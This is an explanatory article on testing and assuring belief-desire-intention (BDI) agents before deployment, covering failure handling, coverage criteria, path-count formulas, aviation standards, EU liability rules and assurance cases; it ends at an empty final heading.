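# Can testing assure BDI agent systems before deployment?

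## What a BDI agent is and what testing one involves

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that holds beliefs and goals and acts by selecting plans from a stored library. Its beliefs are data about its surroundings and itself, and they may be incomplete or wrong. A goal is something the agent is to achieve, and a plan is a recipe that a programmer wrote in advance. Once the agent commits to a plan and begins to run it, the plan becomes an intention. The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose theory treats people as planning agents. The computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later gave it a precise logic. Testing deals with the implementation, which the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) presents as a third perspective alongside the philosophical and logical ones. From this perspective, beliefs, desires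 and intentions are the main data structures of a running program.

BDI agents are older than the systems running on large language models that many readers will now associate with the word "agent". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces BDI agents to the tradition of logical reasoning. Their plans are stored in the plan library as readable code, so a reviewer can list every plan an agent has before it runs, but not the order in which the agent will use them.

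Researchers have proposed BDI agents for healthcare, coordinating several drones, social simulation and cyber-security, according to *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026). They have also proposed them for robotics. In *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms* (2026), a BDI agent steers a small robot through a maze by the left-hand rule, using a framework built on a simplified variant of Jason, a BDI platform. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) also uses Jason, for robots that explain their actions. These are research systems, so they provide little evidence of how many BDI agents companies rely on.

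### Three plans for getting home

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, explain the mechanism with an agent that has to get home. Its library holds three plans, all with the same trigger, the goal "go home":

| Plan | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|
| A (train) | A train is imminent | Walk to the train station; check that the train is on time; catch the train; walk home |
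| B (bicycle) | It is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | Cycle home |
| C (bus) | Always true | Walk to the bus stop; check that buses are running; catch the bus; walk home |

The context condition is a test on the agent's beliefs that decides whether a plan may be used now. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, find the same trigger, condition and body in BDI systems from the early dMARS to the more recent CANPlan. What happens when the goal arrives is also much the same across many platforms:

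1. The goal comes in, either from outside or from a plan that is already running. Most platforms represent it as an event.
2. The interpreter, the part of the platform that runs the agent, collects every plan whose trigger matches. These are the relevant plans, and for "go home" there are three.
3. It checks each context condition against the current beliefs and keeps the plans whose condition is true. These are the applicable plans. If it is raining and no train is imminent, only the bus plan is left. If nothing is left, the goal fails, and so does any plan that posted it.
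4. It selects one applicable plan and runs the body. Each step is either an action, which can succeed or fail, or a sub-goal, for which the whole procedure starts again from the top.
5. If a step fails, the plan fails. The interpreter crosses that plan off, checks the conditions of the others afresh and runs another applicable plan. The goal fails only when no untried applicable plan remains.

The last step is failure handling, which causes most of the difficulty in testing these agents. Suppose a train is due soon and the agent sets off to take it home (Plan A). At the station it finds that trains are delayed. It can't cycle (Plan B) because it is raining, so it walks to the bus stop, where it learns of a bus strike. By then the rain has stopped, so Plan B, which was not applicable when Plan A failed, now is, and the agent cycles home.

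By the time the agent tries Plan B after two failures, it has walked to the station and then to the bus stop, and nothing undoes those walks. Plan B's condition requires only that the agent has a bicycle, not that the bicycle is nearby. If the bicycle is still outside the office, Plan B works when the agent tries it first but not when the agent tries it after the two failures. A tester who tries each plan separately from the office door will not find this fault, because the condition is adequate when the agent starts there.

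Platforms differ in how they choose among applicable plans, and Winikoff and Cranefield make no assumption about it, so a tester should not assume without checking that Plan A will be tried first. If a plan's context condition contains variables, the plan can be applicable in more than one way. For example, a bus plan that requires "a stop nearby" yields two candidates when there are two stops nearby. The code that posts the goal contains no instructions for choosing a plan, so a programmer can add a taxi plan without changing anything else. The taxi plan then immediately becomes a possible response everywhere in the program that "go home" occurs, including places the programmer was not thinking about.

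An agent may have several intentions at once. Baiardi and colleagues describe its execution as a repeating loop with three phases. The agent first senses, updating its beliefs from percepts and messages. It then deliberates, choosing an event to handle, a plan for that event and an intention to advance. Finally, it acts by executing one action of that intention. Its beliefs can therefore change between two steps of the same plan, and it can execute steps of an unrelated plan in between.

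### The goal-plan tree

The possible choices form a goal-plan tree. The goal "go home" is at the top, with a branch to each of the three plans. It is an "or" node because only one plan has to work. Each plan branches into its steps and is an "and" node because all of them have to work. In the example, every step is an action, so the tree ends there. If "walk to the train station" were instead a sub-goal, "reach the station", it would have its own branches, perhaps one plan for walking and one for taking a taxi, and each of those plans could need further sub-goals.

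A path is one complete sequence of successful and failed actions that an execution can produce. The smallest tree with a choice has one goal and two plans, each with a single action, *a* or *b*. It has six paths. The agent may succeed with *a* or *b* on the first try, fail at either one and then succeed with the other, or fail at both in either order. Without failure handling there are only four paths, because a failed action ends the execution. The set of all paths is the behaviour space, which becomes enormous even for fairly small trees.

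### What platforms do when a plan fails

When a plan fails, the most common response, though not the only one, is to try another applicable plan. The commercial platform JACK does this, as do its predecessors PRS and dMARS and its relatives UM-PRS and JAM.

Jason leaves more to the programmer. When a plan for a goal fails, Jason generates a new event, written as the goal with a minus sign in front. In the example from Jason's documentation page *Class fail_goal*, the failure of !go(1,3) generates -!go(1,3). The programmer may write a plan for that event. Bordini and Hübner explain in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* that the agent's earlier actions have already changed its surroundings, and it may have to reverse some of them before it tries something else. The failure plan can do this and then post the original goal again. If the programmer has written no failure plan, or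 if that plan also fails, the interpreter drops the whole intention.

The language 2APL has plan repair rules, which replace a failed plan with a different one. Dastani (2008), in *2APL*, gives an example from a grid world. If a plan that begins with two steps east fails, a rule substitutes one step north, two east and one south, then continues with the rest of the old plan. A plan fails when its next action fails, and what makes an action fail depends on its type. An action on the environment fails if, for instance, the environment raises an exception, and a test action fails if the agent's beliefs and goals do not support it. The failed action stays in the plan, which is blocked until a rule repairs it.

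So the same three go-home plans produce different behavior on different platforms, and test results from one platform are poor evidence about another. In JACK, if the train is late, the agent takes the bus, or the bicycle if the weather allows. In Jason, if the train is late and the agent has no plan for the failure event, it stops trying to get home, even though the bus plan is applicable. In 2APL, the outcome depends on which repair rules the programmer wrote.

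The differences also limit how general any analysis can be. Winikoff and Cranefield restrict theirs to platforms that retry plans, because repair rules can be so arbitrary that no general conclusions can be drawn about them. They note that Jason programmers can reproduce the retrying behaviour with a short standard pattern. Posting the failed goal again is not equivalent, because an interpreter that keeps no record of the plans it has tried can select the same failing plan for ever.

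### Tests, oracles and coverage

A test runs a program from a chosen starting situation and compares what happens with what should have happened. A test suite is a collection of tests. The oracle is whatever makes the comparison, such as a person watching the screen, a file of expected outputs or a formal specification. For the go-home agent, the starting situation includes the agent's beliefs, and the tester must also decide what will happen on the way, such as delays, strikes and changes in the weather.

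In white-box testing the tester reads the program and uses its structure to choose the tests. (Black-box testing works from the specification alone.) Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, equates a single test with one path through the program's control-flow graph, the diagram of which step can follow which. A coverage criterion then says which parts of that diagram a suite must exercise to count as adequate. A five-line program is enough to define the usual criteria:

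```
1  read x
2  if x > 0
3     then do A
4     else do B
5  do C
```

Statement coverage requires every statement to run in at least one test. Branch coverage, also called all-edges coverage, requires every outcome of every choice to occur at least once, so the condition on line 2 must be true in one test and false in another. All-paths coverage requires the tests to follow every route from start to finish. There are two routes here, 1-2-3-5 and 1-2-4-5. One test with x = 1 and one with x = −1 satisfy all three criteria.

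Small changes to the code can make the criteria require different tests. Without line 4, the test with x = 1 alone runs every remaining statement, but branch coverage still requires a run in which the condition is false. If line 4 stays and a second if/else, on another input, is added after line 5, two tests can still take every branch, but there are now four paths. With ten such choices in a row, two tests are still enough for branch coverage, but all-paths coverage needs 1,024.

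Even all-paths coverage does not require testing different values of a program's variables. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a program with the single statement x := x ∗ x. Any test covers its only path, but the program has as many different runs as there are values of x.

Most of the choices in a BDI program depend on which applicable plan the interpreter selects and whether each action succeeds, rather than on "if" statements. Three tests of the go-home agent, with a punctual train, a dry evening and a running bus, can execute every step of every plan without triggering failure handling, so they miss the misplaced-bicycle fault. All-paths coverage would require a test in which the other plans fail first.

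To follow a given path, the tester has to control both kinds of choice. Winikoff and Cranefield did this in JACK for two small artificial trees. Each action printed its name and then succeeded or failed according to an input, which also decided which plan went first, and a test harness worked through every input. For the smaller tree, with actions *a* and *b*, JACK produced exactly the six sequences given above. For the larger, with two layers of goals, it produced 162, again matching the abstract model of execution. This is good evidence that JACK-type platforms follow the cycle described here. It also shows how much control exhaustive testing takes, since the actions were print statements whose success or failure the tester set. On real hardware, as Baiardi and colleagues observe, the operating system's scheduler can make the order of execution unpredictable, so a repeated test may take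 a different path.

### A successful run may be wrong

A BDI interpreter classifies each run by whether the goal succeeded or failed, but this result is not a reliable oracle for testing. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of an agent that controls the traffic signals at an intersection. It sets every light to green, each action succeeds, and it achieves its goal, although the behaviour is incorrect. Another traffic agent has to route cars between two points when an accident has blocked the key bridge between them. It fails to achieve its goal, which is correct in the circumstances.

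An agent succeeds when enough of the steps in its plans work, but it is correct only if its behaviour meets a specification, which has to come from somewhere other than the goal. For the intersection, the specification would include a rule that conflicting directions never have a green light at the same time, which the first agent's goal evidently left out. Winikoff and Cranefield analyse how many runs a tester would need. They do not model specifications, and judging each run is additional work.

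Many BDI languages allow a change in beliefs, instead of a goal, to trigger a plan. The tester then has even less information about what the plan should achieve. Bordini and colleagues mention a robot that returns to its charging station when the battery runs low. The purpose is presumably to keep the charge above some threshold, but in the usual style of programming neither the purpose nor the threshold appears in the plan, so whoever writes the oracle has to ask the designer for both.

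## Who has to be convinced before deployment

Winikoff and Cranefield write that, before a system is deployed, someone has to convince the people who will rely on it or "those who will be responsible if it fails". These are often different people. A failure could also hurt people who belong to neither group, and nobody has to convince them.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store, with a BDI agent deciding where it goes next. The rover takes radiation readings at each waypoint and must keep a minimum distance from the steel drums that hold the waste. Suppose a software firm writes the agent's plans, a site company runs the rover, a regulator licenses the site and an insurer covers it. Suppose also that a technician sends the rover on its rounds while a contractor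 who doesn't know about it repairs the lights in the next aisle.

| Who | What a failure costs them | Evidence they can judge | Power to stop deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (software firm) | Repairs, lost contracts, compensation claims | The plans, test logs and proofs themselves | Can refuse to release the agent |
| Operator (site company) | Downtime, clean-up, injured staff, perhaps its licence | Trials on its own site; the developer's account of the tests | Can refuse to buy, and can switch the rover off later |
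| Certifying authority (regulator) | Harm it exists to prevent; its credibility | Documents in a set form, audits, answers to its experts' questions | Can withhold approval where the law requires approval |
| Insurer | Payouts | Past losses, of which a new system has none; compliance with standards | Can refuse cover or make it expensive |
| User (technician) | Injury, wasted work, blame for trusting or overriding the rover | Its everyday behaviour and any explanations it gives | Usually only a stop button and a complaint |
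| Injured third party (contractor) | Health, life, property | Nothing beforehand; later, whatever a court makes the developer disclose | None; can only claim compensation afterwards |

The developer has the best evidence but also wants the sale. The contractor may lose the most, yet sees no evidence until after an accident. Details about the tests can also get lost when the developer shares the results. The developer may know that all 5,000 passed tests began with the rover at its charging station, while the insurer sees only the number 5,000. The operator is somewhat better off if the developer writes the acceptance criteria as short stories about the rover's work.

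### How aviation turns severity into a test requirement

Civil aviation has a settled procedure for deciding how much evidence is enough. Authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit to fly. Engineers first work out what would happen if an aircraft function failed, and the severity of the result sets the level of the software behind it.

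| Level | Effect of a failure | Code coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Statement, decision, and modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | Statement and decision coverage |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Statement coverage |
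| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or more work for the crew | None, though tests against the main requirements remain |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

Decision coverage is roughly the branch coverage defined earlier. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires every condition within a decision to take both values, and the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. The tests must also use every entry and exit point of the program.

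The bicycle plan's context condition, "it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle", shows how MC/DC differs from decision coverage. Two tests satisfy decision coverage: a dry evening with a bicycle, when the plan is applicable, and a wet evening with a bicycle, when it isn't. A plan that mistakenly omitted the bicycle check would pass both. MC/DC requires a third test, a dry evening without a bicycle, which exposes the mistake. For a decision with *n* independent conditions, MC/DC requires at least *n* + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

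However, all three bicycle tests can start at the office door, so even MC/DC, the strictest aviation criterion, does not require a test that would find the bicycle left behind after two failed plans. MC/DC covers the conditions within each decision, not the order of decisions. Platforms such as Jason present another difficulty because the interpreter is a Java program that takes the plan library as input, so tests could cover all of the interpreter's code while using only a few of the plans. A developer seeking approval would have to agree with the authority that coverage applies to the plans too.

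Testers working to DO-178C must derive their tests from the requirements, rather than write them just to hit every line, and then measure which code the tests reached. If the tests did not reach some code, the testers must find out whether a test or requirement is missing or the code has no purpose.

A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with formal methods, which analyse the software mathematically. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and the developer must justify every assumption. Code coverage can't be measured without tests, so the developer must instead show that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or surplus parts. A proof about source code counts only if the developer shows that the property survives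 compilation. Some tests on the real hardware are still required.

Formal proof is attractive for BDI agents because one proof can cover every order in which plans might fail. But in 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield judged that formal methods could not yet be applied to agent systems of industrial size, so the supplement permitted an approach that few developers could have used.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

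Most software needs no authority's approval, so the law acts mainly through the threat of liability for damage. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. As of early December 2026 it does not yet apply, and products already on sale will stay under the 1985 rules. The directive also depends on national laws. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing these laws by late summer, and twelve more countries had drafts.

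Under the new rules, software itself counts as a product. The firm that develops an agent is liable if a defect in it causes damage, and so is a company that sells the agent under its own name. A manufacturer that builds the agent into a rover is liable for defects in the agent as well as in the rover. Free and open-source software that is not part of any commercial activity is exempt. Volunteers who maintain a BDI platform would therefore not be liable, but a company that sold a product built on it could be liable for the platform's defects.

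The injured person has to prove only the defect, the damage and the link between them, not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A defect in a BDI agent could still be hard to prove, because the claimant would have to work out which of its many possible paths the agent took and why. The European Union therefore lets a court order the developer to disclose evidence, in a form that is easy to understand if necessary. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes the defect. It also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. To rebut either presumption, the developer will need good records of what it tested and what the agent did. Reed Smith advises companies to find out now where their testing information is and how quickly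 they could explain it.

A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence seems unlikely to protect a BDI developer whose program has a fault on an untested path. Nobody can run every path of a large agent program, but the defence depends on whether existing knowledge allowed the fault to be discovered, not on how long a complete search would have taken. A single well-chosen test would have found the misplaced bicycle. No court has ruled on this question because the rules do not yet apply, and Finland will not allow the defence. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates also cannot escape liability by arguing that an update introduced the defect after the sale. If the developer adds a taxi plan in an update a year later, it is liable for what that plan does everywhere in the program.

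The cover has large gaps. If the rover ran over the contractor's foot at a site in the EU, the contractor could claim. The site company could not claim for its dented drums, because the rules exclude property used only for professional purposes. The rules also don't cover money that an agent loses without injuring anyone or damaging anything. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the new liability for personal injury with JPMorgan's position that the customer bears its AI agent's losses. A proposed AI Liability Directive might have helped with claims outside product liability, but the Commission withdrew it. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were split over reviving such rules. Jahangir (2026) introduces a discussion of the same gap in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* and also asks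 who is responsible when an agent causes harm during testing, before it is on sale.

### The duty to test before sale

The EU's AI Act is meant to apply earlier. According to *Article 9*, the European Commission's official online text of that part of the Act, providers must test high-risk AI systems before placing them on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Such a threshold limits how often something goes wrong, for instance by requiring that the rover come too close to a drum in fewer than one patrol in 10,000. A system can meet the threshold in tests that cover very few paths, if the untested paths are rare in the conditions the tester chose.

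This duty does not apply in December 2026 either. It was due to start in August, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. Machinery, which would probably include the rover, gets equivalent requirements through its own regulation by the later date, and aviation keeps its own authorities and procedures. A type of system already on the market before the duty begins is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether adding ten plans to a BDI agent changes its design significantly.

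The first dispute might be over whether a BDI agent is an AI system under the EU AI Act. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and an opposing lawyer would describe a plan library that way. But the EU's list of codes for what outside assessors are competent to examine includes one for symbolic and knowledge-based AI, so lawmakers evidently expect the Act to cover some such systems. Among the uses listed in Annex III, outside assessors currently have a role only in biometric systems, and for the others the company that wants to sell the system decides whether it has passed.

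### Putting the evidence into an argument

An assurance case gives a regulator the reasons a system is safe, which test reports alone do not. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is fit for a stated use. It starts with a claim, for example that the rover is acceptably safe to patrol this store while people are working there. The developer divides this into smaller claims, such as that the agent never chooses a waypoint too close to a drum, that its map is accurate and that a technician can always stop it. The developer then supports each smaller claim with evidence, which may be tests, a proof or a site survey, and states the assumptions behind it.

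A regulator can then challenge a particular step. If the evidence for the first claim is 5,000 passed tests, they support the claim that the agent chose safe waypoints in the situations tested, but they don't establish that it never chooses an unsafe one. The developer can supply a proof, put a separate distance limit on the motors or weaken the claim. The format makes such gaps easier to find but doesn't fill them. It also makes it easy for an author to start from the conclusion and collect whatever supports it.

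### Explanation and recourse

Strong evidence may still not convince the technician or the contractor. *Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2018) argues that appropriate trust, where people trust the systems that deserve it and distrust the others, has three prerequisites: verification and validation, an ability to explain decisions, and recourse, which is a way for people to get compensation when a decision harms them. Recourse is needed because no system is perfect, but it need not involve a lawsuit. New Zealand's national scheme, for example, covers personal injuries to all residents and visitors. A recorded explanation of why the agent acted can also support a claim.

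Winikoff presents this as a research agenda and has no experiment showing that trust disappears when one of the three is missing. People do trust unverified systems, which he calls excessive trust, so his argument is more about when trust is deserved than when it occurs. He supports the need for explanation with Teach and Shortliffe's survey of physicians, who considered the ability to explain advice the most important feature of a computer adviser and did not insist on perfect accuracy. But a physician can reject bad advice after hearing the reasons, whereas the rover may already have moved by the time anyone hears its reasons.

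BDI agents are well placed to explain their actions because they can report their goals, beliefs and plans. If the technician asks why the rover went to Waypoint C instead of B, Luckcuck and colleagues' design would produce an answer citing the obstacle its sensors detected on the way to B. It is less clear which reason an agent should give. Winikoff describes an experiment by Harbers with a firefighting agent that had 26 goals and carried out 16 actions. People preferred some actions to be explained by the goal behind them and others by the next action they made possible. An agent can also report its reasons accurately without revealing a fault elsewhere in the system. If a camera program mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the agent's belief would explain the detour but not the error. *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2024) therefore calls for explanations that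 span all the components of a system.

Luckcuck and colleagues also want inspectors to be able to ask about things the rover has not done. An inspector could ask why it can't go to Waypoint X, and the agent would try out the instruction internally and report that X is too close to a drum. This is a useful test that needs no programming skill, but it is only one test, run with the beliefs the agent holds at that moment. The agent might answer differently after two plans had failed.

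For stakeholders without a background in logic, they suggest translating verified properties into natural language, so that people can check whether the developer proved what they needed. Their paper spends two sentences on this suggestion and doesn't describe a working translator or a trial of one. Their example property, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached the goal location, would need careful translation. A site manager could easily read it as a promise that the rover will arrive, but the rover may believe it has arrived when it hasn't, and "eventually" sets no deadline. A good translation would have to keep both points and state the proof's assumptions, even though this would make it less reassuring.

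### When passing the tests only moves the blame

A sceptic could object that much of this gets the company to sign without making the agent safer. The developer and the site company agree on a test suite, the agent passes, the company signs, and the company is then responsible for any later failure outside the suite. If the agent passed every test at the first attempt, the tests did not change the agent that goes into service.

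This is often a fair description of the position between the two companies, since they can allocate losses by contract however they like. It is less accurate for the injured contractor. European Union law does not let a contract limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, and passing a test suite is not one of the listed defences. A product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective, but a manufacturer that follows all of these rules gets no presumption that its product was safe.

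The worry about risk is harder to dismiss, and it applies to assurance cases as well as tests. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been completed only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Explanations carry a similar danger. Luckcuck and colleagues cite research in which explanations made up for mildly undesirable behaviour by an agent. That is welcome if the behaviour was harmless, but it does not reduce the risk.

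Testing reduces risk when developers repair the faults it reveals, or when a bad result stops a deployment. The site company should therefore ask how many faults the suite found, what the developer changed afterwards and which result would have prevented the release. For a BDI agent, it should also ask how many of the tests made one or more plans fail before another succeeded. However, Winikoff and Cranefield point out that if a program has about 10 trillion paths, tens of thousands of tests cover only a tiny fraction of one percent of them.

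## Counting the paths a complete test suite would need

A BDI program with 21 goals and 42 short plans can have more than 20 trillion paths. Winikoff and Cranefield reach figures like this by counting the orders in which an agent can try its plans and the points at which each plan can fail. They published a first version of the analysis in 2008 and the fullest one in 2014.

All-paths coverage is often considered impractical, mostly because a program with a loop has infinitely many paths. A goal-plan tree without loops has a finite number, so it is possible to calculate how large a complete test suite would be. The two researchers chose this criterion because an agent's history matters, as in the misplaced bicycle example.

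### The go-home agent by hand

The go-home agent is small enough that its paths can be counted without formulas. Its train and bus plans have four actions each, and its bicycle plan has one. The count assumes that all three plans stay applicable throughout and that the interpreter may try them in any order. A failed action ends its plan, so a plan with four actions can succeed in one way and fail in four.

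Without failure handling, the agent picks one plan and cannot try another if it fails. There are three successful paths, one for each plan, and 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 failed ones, so twelve tests would cover them all.

With failure handling, the agent fails to get home only if all three plans fail. In any given order they can do so in 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 ways. Three plans have six possible orders, which makes 96 failed paths. The successful paths depend on how many plans fail first:

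- If the first plan succeeds, there are 3 paths.
- If one plan fails and the next succeeds, there are 18, because either of the two remaining plans can follow any of the nine failures.
- If two plans fail and the last succeeds, there are 48. The train and bicycle plans can fail together in 4 ways, the train and bus plans in 16, and the bicycle and bus plans in 4. That makes 24, and each pair can fail in either order.

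The total is 69 successful paths and 96 failed ones, so a complete suite needs 165 tests instead of 12. If a programmer adds a taxi plan with two actions, booking the taxi and riding home, the suite grows from 12 tests to 15 without failure handling, and from 165 to 1,357 with it.

### Formulas for larger trees

For larger programs, Winikoff and Cranefield use a uniform tree, in which every part has the same shape. They call this assumption clearly unrealistic, but it makes exact formulas possible. Four numbers describe the tree:

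- *j* is the number of applicable plans for each goal.
- *k* is the number of sub-goals in each plan, except for the leaf plans at the bottom, which have none.
- *d* is the depth, meaning the number of layers of goals.
- *l* is the number of actions before the first sub-goal, between sub-goals and after the last one. A leaf plan consists of *l* actions.

The agent pursues its sub-goals one after another, which keeps the path counts down. If two sub-goals of five steps each ran in parallel, their steps could interleave in 252 ways.

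Write S for the number of successful paths through a goal or plan and F for the number of failed ones. A leaf plan has S = 1 and F = *l*. With failure handling, the rest follows from four formulas:

```
F(goal) = j! × F(plan)^j
S(goal) = sum over i from 1 to j of  [j! / (j − i)!] × F(plan)^(i−1) × S(plan)
S(plan) = S(goal)^k
F(plan) = l + [F(goal) + l × S(goal)] × [S(goal)^k − 1] / [S(goal) − 1]
```

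In the first two lines, "plan" means one of the goal's own plans, and in the last two, "goal" means one of the plan's own sub-goals. The calculation therefore starts with the leaf plans and works upwards.

**A goal fails** only when all *j* of its plans have failed. The plans can be tried in *j*! orders (*j*! is *j* × (*j* − 1) × … × 1), and in each order they can fail in F(plan)^*j* ways, so the goal can fail in *j*! × F(plan)^*j* ways. The calculation is the same as for the 96 failed journeys home, except that all the plans now have the same number of ways to fail.

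A goal succeeds on its *i*-th attempt if *i* − 1 plans fail and the next one works. There are *j*!/(*j* − *i*)! ways to choose *i* plans in order. Each failing plan contributes a factor of F(plan), and the last plan contributes S(plan). Summing from *i* = 1 to *i* = *j* gives the second formula.

A plan succeeds only if all *k* sub-goals succeed, so the number of ways it can succeed is the product of the number of ways each sub-goal can. Actions don't change this total, because each can succeed in only one way.

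**A plan fails** at one particular step, after everything before it has succeeded. Take a plan with two sub-goals and *l* = 1, so that its body is action, sub-goal, action, sub-goal, action. Suppose each sub-goal has S = 4 and F = 2:

| Step that fails | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| First action | 1 |
| First sub-goal | 2 |
| Second action | 4 (the ways the first sub-goal can succeed) |
| Second sub-goal | 4 × 2 = 8 |
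| Third action | 4 × 4 = 16 |

The plan can fail in 31 ways. The last formula generalises this sum. Its first term, *l*, counts the ways to fail during the actions before the first sub-goal. Each sub-goal and the *l* actions that follow it then add F(goal) + *l* × S(goal) ways to fail, multiplied by S(goal) once for each sub-goal that has already succeeded. The fraction is a compact way to write 1 + S(goal) + S(goal)² + … + S(goal)ᵏ⁻¹.

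### Three layers of goals

With *j* = *k* = 2 and *l* = 1, every goal has two plans and every non-leaf plan has two sub-goals. At depth 1, the goal has two leaf plans, each with a single action. The goal can succeed in 2 + 2 = 4 ways and fail in 2, so this tree, the smallest with a choice, has six paths.

At depth 2, each of the top goal's plans contains two such goals. A plan therefore succeeds in 4² = 16 ways and fails in 31. The top goal succeeds at the first attempt in 2 × 16 = 32 ways and at the second in 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways, which makes 1,024. It fails in 2 × 31² = 1,922 ways. One more round gives the third layer:

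| Depth | S(plan) | F(plan) | S(goal) | F(goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 31 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| 3 | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 | 6,332,669,231,104 | 18,236,584,323,602 |

At a thousand tests a second, which is plausible only in a fast simulation, running the suite for depth 3 would take about 780 years. A fourth layer would bring the total to about 6 × 10⁵² tests.

If each plan has one sub-goal instead of two, the formulas give 64 successful and 98 failed paths at depth 2, which add up to the 162 sequences from the JACK experiment.

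Without failure handling, the same three-layer program has only 128 successful and 614 failed paths, and the suite would finish in less than a second. A successful run meets seven goals (one at the top, two below it and four below those) and chooses between two plans at each, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Winikoff and Cranefield take this part of the analysis from a 2004 book by Lin Padgham and Winikoff, which did not consider failure.

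### Why failure handling dominates

They worked out the counts for four trees, all with *l* = 1:

| *j*, *k*, *d* | Goals | Plans | Actions | S, F without failure handling | S, F with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 21 | 42 | 62 | 128; 614 | 6.33 × 10¹²; 1.82 × 10¹³ |
| 3, 3, 3 | 91 | 273 | 363 | 1,594,323; 6,337,425 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷; 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 2, 3, 4 | 259 | 518 | 776 | 1.10 × 10¹²; 6.52 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷; 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
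| 3, 4, 3 | 157 | 471 | 627 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰; 4.18 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴; 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

They had expected a large behaviour space, but the size of this effect surprised them. It comes from how the paths for a goal are counted. Without failure handling, the agent uses only one of the alternative plans in any run, so their counts add up and F(goal) is *j* × F(plan). With failure handling, a single run can go through all of them, so their counts multiply and F(goal) is *j*! × F(plan)^j. This multiplication happens again at every layer, so each extra layer multiplies the number of digits in the count by roughly *j* × *k*, compared with roughly *k* without failure handling.

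The last two rows show how much the number of plans per goal affects the number of paths. Without failure handling, the tree with 259 goals has over a hundred times as many paths as the tree with 157. With failure handling, the smaller tree has about 10²⁷ times as many paths as the larger one, because each of its goals has three plans instead of two. The number of goals or lines of code is therefore a poor estimate of how hard an agent is to test.

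Winikoff and Cranefield also derive formulas that let the number of plans differ between layers. By these formulas, adding a third plan of the same shape to only the top goal of the 21-goal tree multiplies the number of paths by about nine million. Almost all the new paths combine a failure of the new plan with behaviour the old plans already allowed.

Adding a mechanism for recovering from failure raises the number of ways to fail from 614 to 18 trillion. These figures count paths and don't measure how likely failure is. With recovery, the top goal fails only if every alternative fails, so each of these paths is very unlikely.

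Concurrency is the better-known reason for programs having too many paths to test, because independent processes can interleave their steps in many ways. In the 2008 version, Winikoff and Cranefield compared the second tree in the table with several processes of 13 steps each, but 13 is the number of actions in a failure-free run of the smallest tree. A failure-free run of the second tree takes 25. Even with 25 steps each, four processes can interleave in about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ ways, far fewer than the tree's 10¹⁰⁷ paths.

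### If only a few actions fail

Many of these paths are strange. In most paths through the second tree, more than 40% of the actions fail. A tester might reasonably ignore such paths and cover only those with a few failures.

Limiting the number of failures considerably reduces the paths to test in the two-layer tree. Of its 2,946 paths, eight have no failures, 80 have at most one and 426 have at most two. In the three-layer tree, Winikoff and Cranefield found 1,186,693,266 paths with at most five failures. They considered this number still quite large, but at a thousand tests a second the suite would take two weeks instead of 780 years, which is feasible for a small agent in a fast simulator.

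The approach does not work for larger trees. The second tree has about 4.4 × 10³⁶ paths with at most ten failures. If the limit is instead one failure in every ten actions, there are about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths. Each failure makes the agent try another plan, which lengthens the run and adds more points where it can go differently.

The tester would also have to justify the limit, because failures often share a cause. For example, a storm can stop the trains, close the roads to buses and make cycling impossible on the same evening.

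### Posting a failed goal again

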